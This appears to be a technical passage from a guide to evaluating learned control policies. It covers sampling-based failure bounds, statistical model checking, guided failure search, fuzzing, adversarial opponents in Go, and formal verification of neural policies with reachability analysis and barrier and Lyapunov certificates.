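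The bound also assumes that episodes start from the same distribution in deployment as in the test. If no start state is more than c times as likely in deployment as in the test, the failure probability in deployment is at most c times the bound. Suppose a CartPole policy passes 1,000 episodes from the standard start box, but its user always starts it from a box half as wide in each of the four dimensions. The smaller box has a sixteenth of the volume, so c is 16 and the bound rises from 0.3 to 4.8 percent. The new starts are closer to balance and probably easier, but the test results alone can't show this. If deployment includes starts that were impossible in the test, no finite c exists, so this method gives no bound.

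A simulator can differ from the real machine in other ways. Abuelsamen cites a robot policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and in 47 of 50 trials of the same task on the real arm, so the simulation greatly underestimated the policy's success rate. A bound calculated from simulated episodes applies only to the simulator, whether it overestimates or underestimates real performance.

The episodes must also be fresh, as they must be when estimating an average return. At 90 percent confidence, 45 episodes without a failure show that p is at most 5 percent. Suppose training saves ten versions of a policy, each with a true failure probability of 5 percent, and the evaluator runs 45 episodes with each. The chance that at least one version has no failures is 65 percent. The evaluator can test the chosen version again on new episodes, or apply the Bonferroni correction for ten candidates,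 which raises the requirement from 45 to 90 episodes each.

Stopping at a convenient moment has a similar effect. GS and colleagues calculated how many episodes a policy needs to pass at the 5 percent threshold:

| Failures | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 2 | 105 |
| 3 | 132 |
| 10 | 306 |
| 50 | 1,202 |

Each row is valid only if the evaluator fixed that number of episodes beforehand. If the evaluator instead runs 45 episodes, continues to 77 if one fails, and then to 105, a policy whose failure probability is just over 5 percent would pass at one of these three points about 18 percent of the time, not 10 percent. Budde and colleagues also warn against adding episodes until the interval is narrow enough, which is unsound even with Clopper-Pearson intervals. An evaluator who wants to stop early needs a sequential test, such as the *sequential probability ratio test*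 for comparing two candidate failure rates.

### Statistical model checking

*Model checking* tests whether a system satisfies a property written in temporal logic. The exact version examines every state the system can reach, but there are often too many. *Statistical model checking* instead samples random runs and uses the share that satisfy the property to estimate the probability that the system satisfies it. Each run either passes or fails, so the Clopper-Pearson bound applies unchanged.

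If the requirement has a step limit, such as reaching a charger within 200 steps without entering a corridor on the way, the program can decide it after at most 200 steps. "Never enter the corridor" has no step limit, so a run that has been safe so far may still violate it later. To stop such a run, the program must detect that the system has entered a group of states that it can't leave and that contains no violation.

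To apply the method to a learned policy, the evaluator lets the policy choose every action in a model of the environment, so only the environment's randomness is left to sample. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes an early version, Deep Statistical Model Checking, whose developers tested neural policies on Racetrack, a simplified driving game in which a car must reach the goal quickly without hitting a wall. *ROVER* (2025) applies temporal specifications to recorded trajectories of mobile robots whose policies can't be inspected. It also uses *robustness* measures, which give the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates a requirement. Unlike a count of failures, this margin distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable pass.

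*RECREG* (2026) uses the same technique to block unsafe actions. It samples paths to estimate the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and allows an action only if the estimate is low enough. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to set the number of paths, so an error of at most one percentage point with 95 percent confidence again takes 18,445 paths. The paths come from a transition model estimated from data, so errors in that model add to the sampling error.

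Statistical model checkers have often used weak statistical methods. Budde and colleagues surveyed 11 tools. Five of the eight that let the user fix the number of runs used a sound method for probabilities by default, but only two of the ten that let the user fix the precision did. An evaluator who relies on such a tool should look up which confidence interval it calculates.

### Whether a probability is enough

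König and colleagues argue that no probabilistic guarantee is sufficient for safety-critical use, and that a high-risk policy needs a formal proof. Their CartPole tree is a good example, because the Clopper-Pearson bound on its failure probability is only about 2 in 10 million, yet it fails from 12 of 100 million sampled starts. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that guarantees from sampled runs limit how often violations happen but may not account for the worst case. The worst case matters most when a machine keeps starting from the same position, or when someone is looking for a start that makes it fail.

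GS and colleagues take the opposite view for policies that can't be inspected. A verifier needs a neural network's weights or a decision tree's thresholds, and a vendor that protects its design will not supply them. The buyer can then measure the failure rate or refuse the product.

Sampling can support a stronger claim if the evaluator knows something about the system, such as a *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how fast the outcome can change as the start state changes. If a pole stays well inside its limits from one start state, the constant guarantees that it also stays inside them from every start state within some distance. Enough overlapping neighbourhoods of this kind can cover the whole set of start states. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) notes that most methods for extending results from samples to the whole state space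 need such knowledge, and that guarantees this strong are generally infeasible without it. A decision tree makes such guarantees even harder to obtain, because its action jumps at every threshold and two neighbouring start states can lead to very different episodes.

Proof that a policy never fails can also be impossible when the policy and model are both available. If disturbances can take any value, even a proof can usually establish only a probability. König and colleagues object to "any form" of probabilistic guarantee, which goes too far because it would rule out such proofs too. Their objection is much stronger against accepting a sampled failure rate when the policy and a good model are both available and a single failure could kill someone.

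When a policy's failure rate can only be bounded by sampling, the acceptable bound depends on how often the policy will run and how much harm a failure does. The 5 percent threshold of GS and colleagues permits 50 failures in 1,000 episodes. That might be tolerable for a robot that sorts parcels and can try again, but not for one that lifts patients. With a failure probability of one in 100 million, a fleet that runs 100,000 episodes a day would fail about once in 1,000 days. Supporting that figure by plain sampling would take 300 million episodes without a failure, which is more than eight years of the fleet's operation.

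## Searching for failures that random episodes miss

When failures are rare, random testing runs nearly every episode from start states that don't lead to failure. An evaluator who can choose the start states can concentrate on those that look dangerous. The goal may be *failure search*, which means finding a single failing episode, for example to debug the policy, or *rate estimation*, which means estimating the failure probability p to within some factor.

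Estimating the failure rate is harder than finding a failure because it needs *coverage*, meaning enough episodes from every kind of start that can lead to failure. If a walking robot slips on ice and trips on stairs, an evaluator who tests only ice will find a failure quickly. But an estimate from those episodes will leave out falls on stairs, however many episodes the evaluator runs.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

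Much of the later work builds on *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), in which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained policies to keep a simulated humanoid standing. Each episode started in a random pose and counted as a failure if the head dropped below 0.7 metres. The poses came from episodes in which another policy had kept the humanoid upright, so it was possible to stay standing from each one. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the median policy failed about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure, more than were used in training.

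Their method uses a *failure predictor* f(x), a small neural network that estimates the probability that the policy fails from start state x. Uesato and colleagues trained it on the last 200,000 episodes of the policy's own training, because 300,000 episodes of the finished policy would contain about three failures, too few to learn from. Earlier versions of the policy fell much more often, and the training data already included the start and outcome of each episode. The predictor's inputs were the start pose, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the policy was adding to its actions.

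The predictor can be useful even if its probabilities are wrong. Suppose the failure probability is g(x) times h, where g(x) is the difficulty of the starting state x and h is how prone that version of the policy is to failure. The earlier versions provide plenty of failures from which to learn g. An error in h for the finished policy multiplies every prediction by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of the starting states.

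To search for a failure, the program draws 10,000 random poses, computes f for each, and runs one episode from the pose with the highest score. If the policy passes, the program draws 10,000 new poses and tries again. Scoring the poses takes little computation compared with simulating an episode, and drawing new ones keeps the program from repeatedly testing a pose whose score is wrongly high.

Across five policies, the median expected number of episodes needed to find a failure was 33 with this search and 110,000 with random testing. In a driving simulator, where a failure meant hitting a wall, the search needed 5 episodes instead of 1,000. On the humanoid, it took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning each policy from starts where it had failed during training. That took a median of about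 10,000 episodes and found no failures for one of the five policies, which had learned to handle those starts but still failed from others.

### Correcting for the choice of starts

One failure in 33 chosen episodes says little about how often the policy fails in normal use. *Importance sampling* corrects for the choice of starts. The evaluator draws N start states xᵢ from a distribution q instead of the start distribution μ, sets Cᵢ to 1 if episode i fails and to 0 otherwise, and computes

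$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mu(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, C_i$$

The ratio μ/q is the *importance weight*. If q produces a start 50 times as often as μ does, a failure from that start counts for one-fiftieth. With f*(x) for the true failure probability from x, the expected value of each term is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{\mu(x)}{q(x)}\,f^*(x) \;=\; \sum_x \mu(x)\,f^*(x) \;=\; p$$

The q cancels, so the estimate is unbiased (right on average) as long as q(x) is above zero at every possible start from which the policy can fail.

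Suppose that 1 percent of the humanoid's start poses are twisted, and that the policy falls from one in 100 of these and never from the ordinary poses. The failure probability is then one in 10,000, so a batch of 10,000 random episodes contains one failure on average, and often none. If an evaluator instead takes half of the 10,000 starts from each kind, the policy will fall in about 50 of the 5,000 episodes that start from twisted poses. Each fall has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and 50 × 0.02 / 10,000 gives the correct failure rate of 0.0001.

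Now suppose the policy also falls in 1 of every 10,000 episodes that start from ordinary poses. The true rate almost doubles, to 0.000199. But 61 percent of the time, the 5,000 episodes from ordinary poses contain no fall, and the estimate is still about 0.0001, half the true rate. Each ordinary fall has a weight of 1.98 and adds about 0.0002, so the estimates are right on average. If the evaluator drew only twisted poses, the estimate would stay near 0.0001 no matter how many episodes they ran.

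The fastest way to find one failure is to keep testing the start with the highest failure probability. Uesato and colleagues prove that estimating the failure rate as precisely as possible requires spreading the tests more evenly, with q proportional to μ(x)√f*(x). In the second version of the example, only about 9 percent of the tested starts should be twisted. They approximate this distribution by drawing a start from μ and keeping it with probability √f(x). Errors in f make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as f is above zero wherever the policy can fail.

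On the humanoid, the method needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95 percent probability, while random testing needed 510,000. In the driving simulator, the method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. Uesato and colleagues then compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy saved during training. Later versions were not always more reliable than earlier ones, so the choice of version mattered. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

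Some policies choose their actions at random, so a failure may depend more on an unlucky series of actions than on the starting state. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by changing the model's weights until the rare event becomes common. This method deliberately creates a weaker policy, whereas Uesato and colleagues took weaker policies from the training history. The importance weight of an episode is the probability of its actions under the original model divided by their probability under the altered one. The tests compared the method's estimates with independent ones for more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion.

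### When a search finds nothing

The failure predictor works only if the finished policy fails in roughly the same ways as its earlier versions. If training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may give low scores to the starts that lead to it. The search then skips those starts, and the estimated failure rate is usually too low, as it was with the ordinary poses. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates because they had also run 20 million random episodes on the humanoid. An evaluator who can't run such a check has to assume that the predictor covers the finished policy's failures. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

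A search that finds no failure proves nothing about the starting conditions it did not try. It also does not give the usual statistical bound on the failure rate, because the rule of three applies only to episodes sampled at random, and here a predictor chose them.

Mixing random starts with chosen ones restores a bound on the failure probability p. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses a mixture that leaves every start possible, for a robot policy that fails about once in 2,800 episodes. If a share ε of the starts comes from μ, no importance weight can exceed 1/ε, so p is at most 1/ε times the failure probability under the mixture. With ε = 0.5, 1,000 episodes without a failure give a bound of 0.6 percent, twice the bound from purely random testing. Guided testing is therefore useful when it finds failures. Proving that there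 are none requires a verifier, which looks for counterexamples across the whole start set.

### Fuzzing

A learned predictor needs examples of failures. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that two later search tools, STARLA and Indago, also depend on labelled passes and failures. *Fuzzing*, a method from software testing, can start without labelled examples. A fuzzer makes small random changes to earlier test inputs and uses the results to decide which inputs to change next. For a policy, these inputs are start states or environment settings. One of the first fuzzers for policies, MDPFuzz, also favoured states unlike those it had already covered. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) found that MDPFuzz worked better without this feature.

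In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five fuzzers and random testing on three tasks, running each method five times per task for 12 hours. They counted a failure only if a second, more reliable policy succeeded from the same start. This excludes starts from which no policy could succeed, but also real failures that the two policies share. The table gives average results for two of the tasks: a two-legged robot on rough ground (BipedalWalker) and a car in city traffic (CARLA). QDFuzz looks for failures that differ from each other, and SeqDivFuzz cuts episodes short if they resemble earlier ones.

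| Method | BipedalWalker: episodes | Failures | CARLA: episodes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 444,764 | 8,026 | 2,377 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 1,909 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 2,175 | 195 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 2,067 | 77 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures on all three tasks, but random testing came second on BipedalWalker and on MountainCar, where MDPFuzz was only 2 percent ahead. SeqDivFuzz did badly on BipedalWalker mainly because it ran so few episodes. The gains over random testing are tiny next to the factor of 3,100 on the humanoid, probably because the policies weren't very reliable. They failed in 1.1 to 7.2 percent of random episodes, so a random tester would find a failure every 14 to 91 episodes. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the fuzzers would do on policies that fail once in 100,000 episodes.

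Many failures can also come from a few weaknesses. On CARLA, the failures that MDPFuzz found fell into two groups of similar behaviour, while those from random testing fell into about six. Different methods rarely found failures from the same initial seeds, which suggests that each missed many failures. Kang and colleagues recommend combining several methods.

### Stress testing a self-driving truck

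Sometimes disturbances during the episode cause the failure. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulator while another vehicle cut in front of it (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*). At each step they added an error to the other vehicle's position as the truck perceived it. The planner uses rules and optimisation instead of a learned policy, but the test treats it as a black box, so the same method would work on a learned policy.

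The study compared random errors with two kinds of search. *Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that picks the errors. Its reward is higher for more likely errors and is reduced if the episode ends without a collision. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* trains a generative model on sequences of errors, keeps the 30 percent that bring the vehicles closest together, and trains again on those.

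Random errors caused no collision in 2,000 episodes. After 1,000 training episodes each, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6 percent of 300 episodes and diffusion sampling in 3.1 percent. Only the random episodes measure the truck's collision rate, and they show that it is below about 0.15 percent under this error model. The stress-testing adversary relied on much less probable errors, and its collisions mostly followed one pattern. Diffusion sampling found only nine collisions, but they were more varied and came from errors about as likely as those in random episodes. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

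The error model is an upper limit from a safety specification, not a measurement of the truck's sensors. Warner and colleagues did not test whether the collisions would occur on a real road. An engineer can still replay the five planner failures and look for the mistake.

### Trained opponents in Go

The board game Go has the clearest case of a policy with an excellent average and a systematic weakness. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a head start of two stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He said afterwards that even with that advantage he could not be confident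 of beating it consistently.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network but not read its weights. A new player loses every game against a strong one and learns little, so training began against an early version of KataGo and then used stronger ones. Uesato and colleagues had used weaker versions for the same reason.

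Their first successful opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained again. The new opponent got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99 percent confidence until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The new opponent loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already well beyond the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the opponent still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the opponent took 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

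The 97.3 percent is not KataGo's failure rate in ordinary play. People had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Importance weights can't convert the figure into that rate, because nobody has a probability distribution over the opponents KataGo will meet. The mix of opponents can also change once people know about a weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

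KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but began winning again after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes the board in local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

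| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack on the December 2023 program was new and did not use a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, which brought a dead group back to life. The other three attacks were variants of the ring, with differences that hardly matter to a human defender.

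The defences did make attacks harder. Another attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the nine-round program, won 81 percent of games when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. The nine-round program also beat all the earlier attackers it had trained against. But resisting known attacks is easy, and it is weak evidence that a program will resist new ones. A fair test of a defence needs an attacker trained after the defence is finished, just as estimating average return needs fresh episodes.

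Both Go studies suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of the program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such methods in a two-player game by freezing each finished policy and training an opponent against it. Policies trained with these methods were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but the new opponent trained against each of them eventually won more than half its games.

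## Proving a property of a neural policy

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. It uses the network's weights to calculate what the network does across the region, instead of running the network on one state at a time. It returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown".

### One decision or a whole episode

A *one-step* check covers a single decision. The evaluator specifies a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the verifier searches for an input in the region that produces a forbidden output. A *closed-loop* check covers the policy and its environment together. The verifier checks whether any episode that begins in the start set can reach an unsafe state.

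A policy can pass a sensible one-step check and still cause a collision. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to stop. Suppose the car can brake at 5 m/s², and a verifier proves that the policy brakes fully whenever an obstacle is within 30 metres. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s when it is 30 metres away, it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle even though the policy acts correctly throughout the last 30 metres, because the mistake came earlier, outside the region that the check covered.

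Kresse and colleagues call the states from which failure is unavoidable the *losing set*. If the evaluator knew this set, the verifier would only have to prove that the policy never moves in one step from a state outside it to one inside it. But computing the set exactly can take too long. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

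Failing a one-step check doesn't settle the closed-loop question either. The policy may choose a forbidden action only in states that it never reaches.

### Exact search

Most verifiers are built for networks of *ReLU* neurons. Such a neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It is inactive when it outputs 0 and active when it outputs z. If we fix which neurons are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a standard algorithm can quickly find out whether any input in the region gives a forbidden output. But each additional neuron doubles the number of possible combinations of active and inactive neurons. The classic test case for verifiers is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations.

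Exact solvers avoid trying them all. An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") fixes one neuron at a time and abandons a combination as soon as its constraints contradict each other. *Mixed-integer programming* gives each neuron a switch d that is either 0 or 1. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities describe the neuron's output y:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,d, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-d)$$

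The constraints force y = 0 when the switch d is 0 and y = z when d is 1. The solver then searches for input and switch values that produce a forbidden output. If it finds some, the evaluator has a concrete state to debug.

A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2$$

Suppose the requirement is that f(x) is at least −0.5. The first neuron is always active because x is never negative. When x is at most 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so f(x) = x. When x is at least 1, both neurons are active and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. Therefore f(x) ranges from 0 to 1, so the requirement holds.

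### Propagating bounds and splitting the region

Exact search becomes slow for larger networks. A faster method calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer, and from these a range for the output. In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the two ranges gives

$$[0, 2] - [0, 1] = [0-1,\; 2-0] = [-1, 2]$$

This range contains the true one, [0, 1], but it is too wide to prove that f(x) is at least −0.5. An output of −1 would require x = 0 in the first neuron and x = 2 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it does not record that both neurons receive the same x.

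We can prove the requirement by splitting the region at x = 1. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron's range is [0, 1] and the second neuron outputs 0, so the output range is [0, 1]. For x between 1 and 2, the neurons' ranges are [1, 2] and [0, 1], so the output range is [0, 2]. The lower bound is 0 in both halves, so the requirement holds over the whole region.

*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of x by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. A neuron whose input z can be negative or positive, with l ≤ z ≤ u, satisfies

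$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x − 1) is at most x/2. Then f(x) is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative, and the proof needs no splitting. The slope affects the other bound. With α = 0, the upper bound on f(x) is x, which can be as large as 2. With α = 1 it is x − (x − 1) = 1, which is exact.

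The verifier α,β-CROWN chooses these slopes by gradient methods, much as training chooses weights. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem and bounds each part separately, a procedure called *branch and bound*. It can cut the input region into smaller boxes or treat a neuron's active and inactive cases separately. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Cutting the input works well for policies with a few state variables. For a policy that takes camera images, halving the range of every pixel would create far too many boxes, so splitting neurons is usually better.

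Tools of this kind dominate the annual competition for one-step verification. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won by settling 3,164 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded" (written by AI), came second with 3,108.

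Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one, Vibecheck had none, and Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955. An evaluator can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. Running a second, independently written verifier helps. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

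### Why exact checking is hard

The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. But better verifiers are unlikely to make every network easy to check, because the problem is *NP-hard*. A method that could quickly check any ReLU network could also quickly solve *3-SAT*, a standard hard problem in computer science. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C".

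A ReLU network can represent any such list. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The example clause fails only if A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0, and one neuron detects this:

$$\text{ReLU}(B - A - C)$$

Each clause neuron outputs 1 if its clause fails and 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons' outputs, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

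The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. To exclude them, the network has a second output, the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input is a solution to the 3-SAT problem exactly when it makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that can always determine whether such an input exists can therefore solve 3-SAT. No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists think none exists.

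The competition includes 100 networks built on this principle, with up to 100 variables. The organisers know the right answer for each, so these networks also expose faulty verifiers.

Counting all the unsafe inputs is harder still, because the count must include every counterexample, while a single one is enough to show that the property fails. In the construction above, the count equals the number of solutions to the 3-SAT problem, so computing it is *#P-hard* (pronounced "sharp P"). A count also answers the original question, since the property holds exactly when the count is zero.

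### Which tools scale, and mapping the unsafe region

Marzari and colleagues compared one-step verifiers on policies for aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), an aircraft formation task, CartPole and LunarLander. The verifiers checked whether sensor noise within set limits could lead to an unsafe action. On the ACAS Xu problem they tried, many tools took similar amounts of time. On the policy benchmarks, bound propagation was consistently faster than exact solving as the number of checks grew, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled best.

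They also compared methods that map the unsafe region, meaning all the inputs for which the policy chooses an unsafe action. Developers can use such a map to decide where to collect more training data or when a backup controller should take over. The table gives the share of the unsafe region that each method found and the time it took.

| Policy | Exact | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
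| Aircraft collision avoidance | 100%, 6,352 s | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| CartPole | – | 75.5%, 32 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | – | 75.1%, 85 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
| Aircraft formation | – | 78.7%, 656 s | 85.0%, 260 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

On the collision-avoidance policy, leaving the last tenth of the region unmapped made the mapping about 500 to 20,000 times as fast. PREMAP had no error on any of the four policies. The other two methods rely partly on sampling and had errors of up to 0.5 percent.

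None of the three approximate maps can prove that a policy is safe, because the unsafe inputs they miss look the same as safe ones on the map. A guarantee requires a map that never marks an unsafe input as safe, even if it marks some safe inputs as unsafe. Some methods produce such a map by computing an outer boundary that encloses every unsafe input.

### Following the policy step by step

Let g(s) be the state that follows s when the policy chooses the action. For a closed-loop proof, the verifier starts with R₀ = S₀, the start set, and computes sets that satisfy

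$$R_{i+1} \supseteq \{\, g(s) : s \in R_i \,\}$$

Each R is an over-approximation, a simple shape such as a box that contains every state the policy can lead to after that many steps. If none of the sets up to step n touches the unsafe states, the policy is verified for n steps. If one touches them, the policy may be unsafe, or the overlap may consist only of states that can't occur. For machines that move continuously, the verifier must also enclose the states they pass through between decisions.

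The extra states accumulate from step to step. Suppose the state is a single number s, the policy chooses a = −0.5s, and the next state is s + a. Each step halves the state, so after ten steps from the start set [−1, 1], it is within 0.001 of zero. A verifier that treats s and a as independent would calculate

$$[-1, 1] + [-0.5, 0.5] = [-1.5, 1.5]$$

The interval grows by half at every step and reaches about [−58, 58] after ten. The policy is stable, but the verifier can't prove it from these intervals. If the verifier instead keeps the action as the expression −0.5s, it computes the next state exactly, as s − 0.5s = 0.5s.

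Practical tools use shapes that preserve such dependencies. A *zonotope* is a box that can also be sheared, so it can represent two variables that rise and fall together. A *Taylor model* describes the current state as a polynomial in the start state plus a small error interval. Real networks and equations are nonlinear, so some error remains at every step.

The alternative is to encode the network and several steps of the dynamics as one mixed-integer program. This is more precise, but it doesn't scale to large networks. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) combine the two approaches. They enclose the equations of motion between linear bounds, link the steps of an episode into one large graph, and run bound propagation and splitting on the whole graph, which preserves dependencies between time steps. They report significant improvements but still call scalability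 the central obstacle.

Another way to limit the error is to compute sets backward from the goal as well as forward from the starting states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) does this with backward sets that contain only states from which the policy is certain to reach the goal. Once a forward set lies entirely inside a backward set, the reachability proof is complete.

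Reachable sets can sometimes prove safety for an unlimited time. If the set at one step contains the whole set for the next step, the system can never leave it. Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise-control policies and then obtained such proofs for them within 200 steps.

In another reported example, a driving policy behaved safely in 1,000 sampled episodes, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. By the rule of three, 1,000 episodes without a failure show only that the failure probability is below 0.3 percent, with about 95 percent confidence, so the violation could be a real failure that sampling missed. It could also come from the verifier's over-approximation.

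### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

A *certificate* is a function that assigns a number to each state. The evaluator uses it to prove a long-term property by checking conditions on single steps. The evaluator doesn't have to follow the policy through an episode, so errors can't accumulate from step to step.

A *barrier certificate* B proves that a policy stays safe. It must satisfy three conditions:

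$$B(s) \le 0 \;\text{ for every start state } s$$

$$B(s) > 0 \;\text{ for every unsafe state } s$$

$$B(g(s)) \le 0 \;\text{ whenever } B(s) \le 0$$

Every episode starts with B at or below zero, and no step can take it above zero, so the policy never reaches an unsafe state. In the halving example, suppose states beyond ±2 are unsafe. The function B(s) = |s| − 1 is at most 0 on the start set [−1, 1] and positive beyond ±2. If |s| is at most 1, the next value of B is 0.5|s| − 1, which is at most −0.5. This proves that the system stays safe for any number of steps, even though the boxes kept growing.

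A *Lyapunov function* V proves that the system settles at a target state s*, such as a balanced pole. Its conditions are

$$V(s^*) = 0, \qquad V(s) > 0 \;\text{ for } s \ne s^*, \qquad V(g(s)) < V(s) \;\text{ for } s \ne s^*$$

V is like height in a bowl, where every step goes downhill and the target is at the bottom. In the halving example, V(s) = s² works because the next value is 0.25s². The verifier usually proves these conditions only within some region, so the evaluator then looks for a level c such that all states with V(s) ≤ c lie inside it. Because V decreases at every step, an episode that starts in one of these states stays among them, so they belong to the region of attraction.

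Close to the target, V(g(s)) and V(s) are both almost zero, and even tiny errors in the bounds prevent a proof that V(g(s)) is smaller. Verifiers therefore allow a small tolerance or exclude a small region around the target. The proof then shows that the system gets close to the target, not that it settles there exactly.

An engineer may be able to write down a certificate for a simple system, but for a neural policy, researchers usually train a second network to serve as the certificate, often together with the policy. A trained certificate can violate the required conditions, so it also needs to be verified, as *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) points out. One common procedure alternates between training and verification, adding each counterexample to the training data until the verifier finds no more. If this procedure never succeeds,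 the policy may still be safe, because a different certificate might have worked.

The conditions involve only one step, so a one-step verifier can check them. The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve has nine control tasks, each with only two to six state variables. For each task, it combines the policy, the dynamics and the certificate into a single network, and the verifier must prove two inequalities for every state in a bounded state space. This region is much larger than the neighbourhoods in most one-step checks.

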